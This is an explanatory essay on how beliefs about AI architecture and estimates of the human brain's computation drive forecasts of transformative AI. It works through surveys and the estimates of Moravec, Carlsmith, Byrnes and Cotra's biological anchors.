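# How Assumptions About AI Architecture Change Forecasts of Transformative AI

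## What does it mean for an AI to resemble the brain, and why would that change a forecast?

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, forecasting groups and AI companies have published dates ranging from next year to the next century. Much of this spread comes from different assumptions, often unstated, about what kind of machine the first such system will be. A forecaster who expects a scanned human brain running as software will track progress in microscopes, while one who expects a larger language model will track data centers. Their dates can differ by decades even if they agree on every published fact.

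### Three milestones, and how much the choice matters

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of the essay's more testable conditions is an AI that can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. The definition is based on the AI's effects and does not require a humanlike mind. An AI that only read scientific papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify if it sped up technological progress enough.

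Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a standard of ability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, use the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Other definitions use percentiles. Google DeepMind's scale, summarized in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), rates a general system "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult at most tasks and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a system at the 99th percentile on a wide range of non-physical tasks. All these standards specify what a system can do and leave open how it does it, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats as essential to the concept.

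Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at almost all intellectual tasks. Some authors set a higher standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the term for a system more capable than large organizations of people.

The clearest example of how far a date can move when only the definition changes comes from the RAND review. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and the combined answer was 2116.

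The two dates are 69 years apart, though the milestones sound nearly the same. Sarma and colleagues say the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents were told in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know its cause. It may come from the wording, or from having respondents consider specific occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before they answered about all occupations. The format of the question also mattered. The "every task" milestone had even odds 17 years out when respondents named a year for a given probability, and 34 years out when they named a probability for a given year. We may therefore learn very little about AI from a difference of a decade or two between two surveys.

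The choice of milestone matters in the newest forecasts too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to make human AI researchers dispensable in 2027, but give only a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that evidence about automating AI research does not bear on the step beyond it, which may depend on data from outside AI research.

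Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave 2050 for AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it arrives before 2100. That bar is no higher than the "top experts" one, yet the date is more than twenty years later. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Beliefs about architecture account for much of the remaining disagreement.

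### Four ways to resemble a brain

"Brain-like" can mean at least four things, and an argument that is good for one of them can be worthless for another.

Whole brain emulation is the most literal way for an AI to resemble the brain. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain, reconstruct its neurons and the connections among them, and run the result as a simulation. If it worked, the software should have that person's memories and skills. The engineers would need to know which physical details the copy must include, but they wouldn't need to understand how the brain produces thought, just as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read.

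To build brain-like AGI, researchers would work out, at least roughly, how the brain learns from experience and write a program that learns in the same way. The program would start with almost no knowledge and without a copy of anyone's memories. The whole difficulty is understanding how the brain learns, and a scan of any one person's brain would at most provide clues.

Neuromorphic chips place memory and computation side by side, and their circuits exchange brief pulses only when there is something to signal, as neurons do. Designers build them this way mainly to save energy. Such a chip could in principle run a brain emulation, a brain-like learner or software that resembles neither. It could make advanced AI cheaper to run, but a forecaster who expects better neuromorphic chips still has to say where the software will come from.

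The loosest way for an AI to resemble the brain is to be about the same size. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains, for lay readers, an approach that uses the brain as little more than a measure of size. The approach comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, and its central question is how much it would cost to train a network of today's general kind, about as large as a human brain, to do the hardest things people do. Cotra did not assume that neural networks work like brains, so the common objection that they don't fails to address this argument. A critic has to defend the narrower claim that a network of that size, trained by present methods, would still fail to learn what people learn.

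Today's large language models are closest to this last group and share one principle with the brain. They are networks of very simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from other units and passes on a result. The network's knowledge comes from training, not from programmers writing it in. Training adjusts the weights (the strengths of the connections) until the network's output improves.

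Language models differ from brains in what they learn from and when. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in far more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, then train it further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. After that, the weights mostly stay fixed. A model can use what a user has just told it because that text is still part of its input, but the conversation has no lasting effect on the network, whereas a person's brain keeps changing all day. Language models also depend on a supply of human text that can run out. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that the models will have used up the stock of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032, though synthetic data may replace it. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of that text, so a machine that learned as children do would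 not face the same shortage.

### The units of the argument

Most forecasts in this field use units of computation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Writers use "FLOPS" for both, which causes confusion. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model. Running compute is usually a rate, the number of operations per second that the finished model needs to run. Estimates of the brain's computation are also rates, so a forecaster must convert them into totals before comparing them with a training run.

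Training a model takes far more computation than using it once, because training consists of an enormous number of uses, each followed by a small correction. Whoever has enough computing power to train a model can therefore usually run a great many copies of it.

Algorithmic progress means that better methods reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since some reference year. Genewein and colleagues give rough estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. If a company's largest training run this year uses 10^26 FLOP, next year's would use 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 times as many operations, or 3.75 × 10^26. With the better algorithms, it would perform like a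 run of 11.25 × 10^26 FLOP under this year's methods. Genewein and colleagues round this growth down to tenfold a year and stress that each factor is uncertain. They cite one estimate of sixfold for algorithms alone, which would double the total.

### Where the assumption enters

An assumption about architecture can affect a forecast through how much of some input the system needs, how fast that input grows, and whether the system needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

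Amount and speed fit into one formula. If the milestone needs R units of effective compute, the largest run today has C, and the total multiplies by g each year, then the wait in years is

T = log(R / C) ÷ log(g).

If C is 10^26 FLOP and g is 10, the milestone is three years away if it needs 10^29 FLOP and six years away if it needs 10^32. A thousandfold disagreement about the requirement therefore changes the forecast by only three years. If spending stops growing, so that only chips and algorithms improve, g falls to 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, and the same two requirements are about 4.6 and 9.2 years away. Uncertainty about the requirement changes the forecast more when growth is slow, which is one reason forecasters argue so much about budgets.

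Not every model takes R from the brain. The model of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, originally estimated the effective compute needed to automate programming using data from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take humans. This avoids relying on neuroscience, but the modelers say it is unclear what task length would count as full automation, or whether any finite length would.

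Using the formula also means assuming that effective compute is the scarce input. For an emulation, the scarce input may instead be brain scans, and for brain-like AGI it may be insight, as the table shows.

| Assumed system | What its builders need | What must improve | What they do not yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation of one brain | A complete scan, and enough FLOP/s to simulate it | Scanning, image analysis, computers | Which biological details matter |
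| Brain-like AGI | The brain's way of learning; possibly little training compute | Understanding of how brains learn | The learning method itself |
| Present methods at the brain's scale | Training compute for a very large network | Chips, budgets, algorithms | Nothing essential, by assumption |
| Present methods on their current trend | The effective compute at which the trend reaches the milestone | Chips, budgets, algorithms | Nothing essential, by assumption |

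The formula cannot account for a missing idea. If one is needed, the formula gives only the earliest possible date, and the actual date depends on when the idea arrives and how long it takes to build on it. Sarma and colleagues regard whether a new idea is needed as arguably the central disagreement in the field, and they describe the main camps as idealized positions, not survey averages. People who think incremental improvements to present designs will be enough expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think specific architectural innovations are still missing expect it from the mid-2030s through the 2040s. Those who think deep learning, the use of large many-layered neural networks, has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. The earliest and latest of these forecasts differ by twenty years or more because of a single belief about architecture.

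Shah and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, assume that no fundamental obstacle keeps present methods, broadly understood, from exceeding human level. Skeptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan. Some add that systems with such gaps could not invent their own successors, in which case a forecast could not rely on automated AI research to fill them. Karnofsky replies that a missing breakthrough makes a compute-based forecast too early only if a growing and well-funded field cannot find it in the decades the forecast covers. I find this persuasive as a defense of a forecast of 2055 but much weaker for one of 2027, which leaves researchers almost no time to find anything.

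New ideas can also bring a date forward. A far more efficient way to learn would lower R, perhaps by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and existing chips might then be enough. Expecting brain-like AGI therefore does not by itself imply a late date, because the timing depends on a discovery that could come next year or not for fifty years.

Forecasters have five main methods for turning such beliefs into dates. In a brain comparison, they estimate how much computation the brain performs and when training on a matching scale will become affordable. In an engineering roadmap, they list the missing parts, such as a scanner fast enough for a whole human brain, and estimate when each will be ready. In trend extrapolation, they extend a measured curve, such as METR's task lengths, until it reaches the milestone. In an expert survey, they combine the dates or probabilities that researchers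 give. With base rates, they count how often comparable research efforts have succeeded per year of trying and apply that frequency to the idea that AI is supposed to lack.

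## How much computation does a human brain perform?

The brain comparison is the oldest of these methods. The first forecasters to use it estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then extrapolated the falling price of computers to predict the year a machine that fast would become cheap.

### Dates read straight off a brain estimate

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), the British mathematician Irving John Good expected an "ultra-intelligent machine" within a few decades. *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, gives his date as 1993, plus or minus ten years. Good based his forecast roughly on the number of neurons in the brain, and on when electronic components would be cheap, fast and well organized enough or when people would understand the nature of language. The language condition fits badly into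 this kind of forecast, because hardware price trends can't be used to predict when people will understand language.

The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for a firmer conversion between nerve tissue and computing. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs could already do something like its job. About a million fibers run from the retina to the brain. Moravec assumed that each one signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a computer that matched the retina would need

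1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10^14.

Moravec compared this figure with Deep Blue, which beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the comparison does little to support the brain estimate.

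To get a date, Moravec asked when 10^14 instructions per second would cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that pace, they would reach that price in the 2020s. His estimates had changed considerably over the years. According to AI Impacts, in 1978 he expected cheap brain-equivalent hardware within ten years. He recounts a later estimate in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, where he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of size and got 10^13 instructions per second, a tenth of the 1998 figure.

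The hardware arrived roughly when predicted. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Open Philanthropy, 2020) lists a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s. But nobody had software that would make such a chip think like a person.

Moravec knew that software mattered, but he thought computing power set the pace of progress. He expected factories to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own and then copy the results into the robots. His date, however, is for the robot's $1,000 computer and doesn't account for the factory's. This matters because training a program can take far more computation than running it. In Carlsmith's example, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Some early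 forecasters added a delay for software. Waltz wrote in 1988 that human-level hardware would arrive in 2017 and that human-level AI might take another twenty years. Later forecasts estimated the training computation itself, still starting from a figure for the brain.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be *enough* to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He compared this to planning a brick bridge by studying the only bridge across the river. The builder may learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not whether a cleverer design would need fewer. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods, one of which he applied to two tissues.

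| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Counting spikes through synapses | Number of synapses and how often signals cross them | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up from the retina | Moravec's edge and motion detections | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up from the retina | Neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up from the visual cortex | A neural network that classifies images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
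| Energy limits | The brain's power supply of 20 watts | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication limits | How fast the brain moves information around | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

He puts most weight on counting spikes. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fiber to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's own summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives the arithmetic:

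10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough for a simple model of a spike's effect on the next neuron, and a range of up to 100 allows for possible complications. Values near the middle of each range are 3 × 10^14 synapses, one spike per synapse every three seconds, and 10 FLOP per spike, which give a total of 10^15 FLOP/s.

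Carlsmith allows another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which for 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of that range is enough to run a detailed set of equations describing the neuron's membrane, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary. He assumes that these estimates also cover learning, partly because some of the processes involved are slow, but he regards the amount of computation learning requires as a significant uncertainty. He also assumes that the brain's other chemical and electrical signals add comparatively little.

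Earlier counts of this kind range from 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because they use different firing rates and numbers of synapses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, used 100 spikes per second in 1998, which by itself makes the result 100 to 1,000 times as large as Carlsmith's. All these estimates count spikes through synapses, so they would all be wrong if that is the wrong thing to count.

It is hard to check how much of the brain's detail matters to its computation. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information. Neuroscientists can observe and change far less in a real brain. Carlsmith notes that some experts start from simple models and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start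 from the brain's full complexity and ask for evidence that anything can be left out. With so little evidence, an expert's estimate depends largely on their starting point.

Estimating the brain's computation by scaling up from one tissue avoids the question of which biological details matter, but only if researchers know what that tissue does. The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It anticipates motion, adapts to changing light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the firing of its output cells need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. The brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The choice of measure can therefore change the estimate for the whole brain by a factor of 1,000, which compounds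 the uncertainty about the retina.

Carlsmith compares the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes, with an image classifier that uses 10^9 FLOP per picture. People recognize about ten images a second, so the matching rate is 10^10 FLOP/s. He then scales this up to the whole brain using two guesses. If the part of the cortex that does comparable work has 0.01–0.1% of the brain's capacity, and the classifier would need 100 times more computation to be as good as a person, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up" and takes the result only as weak evidence that his estimate from counting spikes is not far too low.

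The energy method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If each FLOP erased a single bit, that would also be the brain's maximum FLOP/s. Realistic digital circuits erase many more bits per operation, which lowers the figure to about 10^19. However, the brain need not compute in FLOP, and in theory a computer can do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. The method therefore does not give a strict ceiling, though several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that the true requirement is far below the figure it gives.

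Carlsmith reports two estimates that use the communication method, but he did not check them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano judged that the brain moves information no better than the $10,000 graphics chip, which suggests that the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Researchers at AI Impacts compared the brain's signal traffic with that of eight supercomputers, assumed that the brain has the same ratio of computation to traffic as those machines, and estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The gap between these results shows how much the estimate depends on which machine is compared with the brain.

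Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. His academic background is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low numbers. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough.

### A gaming computer, or a million dollars an hour

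Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, argues for a lower number in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He considers an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives a 75% chance that, three years after people learn how to build such an AI, a single gaming computer from January 2023 would be enough to run it at human speed. That computer's graphics card, the RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

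Starting from Carlsmith's count, Byrnes considers 10^14 synapses much likelier than 10^15 and allows 1 FLOP per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He argues that this is still too high, because programmers could write the brain's learning method directly for a chip, without simulating any neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it would need vastly more to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Exact imitation also took much more computing power for the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Good imitations ran on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s, but in 2011 a programmer struggled to make a perfect one run on a 3,000-megahertz computer.

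Byrnes guesses that the computation needed to match the brain could be reduced by a factor of about 100, though he admits that he doesn't justify the number. He therefore treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a conservative upper bound. The argument is strong if researchers understand the brain's learning method well enough to rewrite it, but it doesn't apply if they copy a brain without understanding it.

Memory could still be a bottleneck. Moravec assumed one byte per synapse, or 100,000 gigabytes for the brain. Byrnes thinks people store far less. He estimates that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would compress to 100 gigabytes and contains about 100 times as much verbal and factual knowledge as any person. A person's knowledge of that kind would then take 1 gigabyte. If it occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes. Someone who permanently stored 100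 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same amount.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The new limit exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes, but Byrnes kept his estimate at 75% because he expects programmers to find ways around a shortage of memory.

A commenter on the post objected that graphics cards reach their advertised speed only when they multiply dense grids of numbers. Each neuron in the brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a card that represents these connections as a dense grid spends most of its time multiplying by zero. The commenter put the requirement at 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's limit. The card must also fetch each connection's strength from memory before using it, which takes about 10^14 bytes per second for a single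 brain-sized network. The RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12 bytes per second, so the job would take about 100 cards.

Byrnes replied that the brain's sparse wiring is one way to carry out the computation and that a programmer need not copy it. As evidence, he compared GPT-3 with the language areas of the cortex. GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP for one forward and backward pass. He put the whole cortex at 10^14 FLOP/s, so a tenth of it would use about ten times as much as GPT-3 in the third of a second a thought might take. A dense network therefore seems to do a comparable amount of thinking with less computation. The commenter answered that people learn language from perhaps a hundredth of the text, and that the brain's enormous number of synapses may make this possible. The dispute depends on whether fast learning requires a very large network. If it does, an AI that keeps learning on the job would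 need far more hardware than Byrnes estimates.

Estimates at the high end make human-level AI seem prohibitively expensive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They start from 10^15 to 10^16 and multiply by 1,000, because researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to predict the behavior of one real neuron. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second and, in their view, also computes each time it could fire but doesn't.

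Both factors are open to doubt. The size of the network measures how hard it is to imitate a neuron with that kind of network, which may take far more computation than the neuron contributes to thought, as in the calculator example. Carlsmith knew of the result and treated it as a reason his range might be too low, but not as his best guess. The factor of 100 for silent neurons is at least partly double-counting, because his budget of up to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron already includes continuous decisions about firing.

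Allyn-Feuer and Sanders convert their estimate into an hourly cost using the H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, which they assume performs 10^15 useful FLOP/s and rents for $2.50 an hour. At 10^20 FLOP/s, one artificial worker would need 100,000 chips and cost $250,000 an hour. At 10^21 FLOP/s, the cost would be $2.5 million an hour, and they summarize the range as about $1 million. Under the same assumptions, Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would cost $2.50 an hour and Byrnes's 10^14 would cost 25 cents.

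Their target for transformative AI is $25 an hour, which would require costs to fall by about five orders of magnitude. They accept that an AI might need much less computation than a brain, or much more, and give an 80% chance that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude of their estimate. After allowing for better chips, they estimate a 16% chance of reaching $25 an hour by 2043, assuming that the necessary algorithms and training methods exist.

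### Does an efficient brain dictate the design of AI?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is close to the physical limits for any computer with its power supply and size, and that AGI will therefore have to become brain-like.

His argument starts from the minimum energy needed to switch a bit reliably or send it along a wire. He calculates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt to carry its signals, and that the calculations at its synapses need about the same. The brain uses about 10 watts, so on these figures it could be roughly ten times more energy-efficient.

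Conventional chips use much more energy than the brain because they keep memory and processor apart. Cannell estimates that fetching all the connection strengths of a brain-sized network once, from memory 3 centimeters away, takes about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts. In the brain, each synapse both stores a connection's strength and computes with it, so the strength doesn't have to be fetched. Cannell concludes that efficient AGI will need neuromorphic hardware. He also predicts that such AGI will use data much as people do and need something like an upbringing.

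AI companies do not have to run their machines on 10 watts. Byrnes calculates that a computer using 1,000 times as much power as the brain, or 20 kilowatts, would need $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than the minimum wage. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list a server with eight H100 chips as drawing at most 11 kilowatts, so each chip's share of the electricity costs about 14 cents an hour, compared with the $2.50 an hour they assume for renting the chip. They remark that AGI may be as alien to humans as airplanes are to birds. Birds fly very efficiently for animals that must feed and repair themselves, but engineers had plenty of fuel and built aircraft that work differently.

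Cannell's own figures support this reply. About 1,000 graphics chips could hold one brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it at once, so that each number fetched from memory is used for every copy. He estimates that each copy would need 1 kilowatt or less, which would cost about 10 cents an hour. Efficiency would then matter much less for whether the first copy is possible than for how many copies the world can power, which is billions at 1 kilowatt each or up to a trillion at 10 watts each.

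Cannell also offers evidence that does not depend on energy. Neural networks trained on natural images learn to detect much the same features as the first visual area of the cortex, so engineers and evolution seem to have found similar solutions. Byrnes doubts that such similarities reveal how the brain learns. He imagines a visual cortex that applies the same small filters across the whole image, studied by scientists who know only networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They would find matching features in matching layers and wrongly conclude that the cortex is fully connected too. The comparison suggests that brains and AI systems learn similar things, but it does not show whether they learn them in the same way, which forecasters of brain-like AGI need to know.

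### What an error costs in years

Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 is seven orders of magnitude below the top estimate of 10^21. Under the earlier formula for the wait, each order of magnitude moves the date by 1 ÷ log10(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor.

Errors in estimating the brain's computation most affect forecasts that rely on chip prices alone. At Moravec's rate of one doubling a year, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by 3.3 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders measure recent improvement in computation per dollar at about 27% a year, and at that rate the same error shifts the forecast by almost ten years. Better chips alone would take 48 years to provide the five orders of magnitude they need, so their forecast depends heavily on their high estimate for the brain.

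Forecasts based on effective compute are less sensitive to the brain estimate, even if the training requirement rises in proportion to it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate shifts the forecast by one year, and the whole range from 10^14 to 10^21 corresponds to seven years. At threefold growth, these figures rise to 2.1 years and almost fifteen.

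## How is an estimate of the brain turned into a date?

Moravec turned his estimate of the brain into a date using only the falling price of computers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg used much the same method around 2000, and according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, instead asks when an AI project will be able to afford the computation to train a single "transformative model", whose copies would raise economic growth from roughly 3% to 30% a year.

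She begins by estimating how many operations such training would take with the algorithms and network designs of 2020, and gives the estimate as a probability distribution because it is so uncertain. She then projects three trends: better algorithms, cheaper chips and growing budgets. The probability that someone can afford the training in a given year is the share of the distribution below the number of operations the largest project could buy that year. The three trends come from the computer industry, so the brain affects only the estimate of operations required.

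### Network size and effective horizon length

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, which draws on Carlsmith's work. She assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP/s, because human designs are probably less efficient than nature's. She uses this speed to estimate how many parameters the model would have. In most neural networks, each parameter (usually the weight of one connection) takes part in 1 to 100 operations for each input. She expects that a model would need to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second to keep pace with a person. People speak about 2.5 words a second, for example, and take about a quarter of a second to react. These figures imply 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Her central estimate is 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

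Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra expects the number of examples to grow a little more slowly than the number of parameters, P, and in one worked case she uses 1,700 × P^0.8. The total is then

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8.

F is the number of operations per second of experience, and H, the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience in one example. A second of experience is what a person would take in during one second. For a language model, that is three or four words of text, however fast the chips run.

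An error in the brain estimate therefore becomes almost twice as large, in orders of magnitude, in the training requirement. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as Cotra thinks, F rises tenfold. The network also has ten times as many parameters and needs 10^0.8, or 6.3, times as many examples, so the training requirement rises 63-fold. The gap of seven orders of magnitude between Byrnes's estimate and the highest one becomes a gap of more than twelve in the training requirement.

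The horizon, H, is the largest source of uncertainty in the model. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, describes it in *Grokking bioanchors*, its guide to the report, as roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. A program that predicts the next word can be marked right or wrong after every word, but one that runs a company might need years of experience before anyone can tell whether it did well. The horizon can also be shorter than the task. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

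Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from the claim that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, whether to replace almost any worker or to do the hardest parts of research. The training methods of 2020 were far less efficient. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play. Cotra doubts that researchers could design a learning method as efficient as a person's by hand. She expects them to use ordinary training to find a network that has its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar with animals, whose generations lasted months or years. Finding out which of two similar networks learns better might take just as long.

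She offers a partial check. A person takes hours to learn to play an unfamiliar video game well, so she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She assumes a network smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per second of experience. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Nobody had spent that much, which would explain why nobody had shown such learning. But the check is weak, because researchers would also have failed if they lacked an essential idea.

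There are also reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Developers can train a model to imitate experts, or reward it for steps that human judges consider promising. They can also train it on short steps of reasoning and chain those steps together. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of addition work for numbers of any length. The lessons that take years to learn may also be few and simple, so training would need only a few examples of them.

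Cotra illustrates how much depends on this last possibility. Suppose skills play out over ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times as long as the one before. If 80% of the training examples can come from the shortest timescale, 80% of the rest from the next, and so on, the average example lasts 15 minutes. If the share is 20% at each step, the average is 4.4 years. That is about 150,000 times as long, and the training requirement grows by the same factor.

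### Six anchors, from one lifetime to all of evolution

Cotra considers six hypotheses about what the requirement resembles, three of which differ only in horizon length. The medians below are for 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
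| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
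| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

The three neural-network anchors follow from the formula. With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, the central values give

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 = about 2 × 10^38 FLOP,

close to the long-horizon median. Cotra combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying central values, so the match is only approximate. For the short horizon, the same multiplication gives about 20 times her median.

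The genome anchor is based on the size of human DNA, which contains about 750 million bytes of information, far less than it would take to list every synapse. Evolution searched through genomes, which are compact instructions for building brains. If researchers could do the same, they would have to find 7.5 × 10^8 parameters instead of 3 × 10^14, and training would need far fewer examples. Cotra assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years because evolution took about that long to test a genome.

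Cotra doubts that anyone could quickly design such a network. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at each step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary designs, and researchers would need either to understand how genes build a brain or to invent something equally compact. The mouse example also counts against this anchor, because a mouse's genome is about as long as a person's. If the hypothesis were right, a network that learns new video games should have cost less than $3 million, and someone would probably have built one. She gives the anchor 10% mainly because the size of the genome may indicate how many of an ordinary network's training examples have to be long.

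For the evolution anchor, she counts about 600 million years since the first neurons, or 10^16 seconds. She assumes that 10^21 animals were alive at any moment and that each had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing about 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

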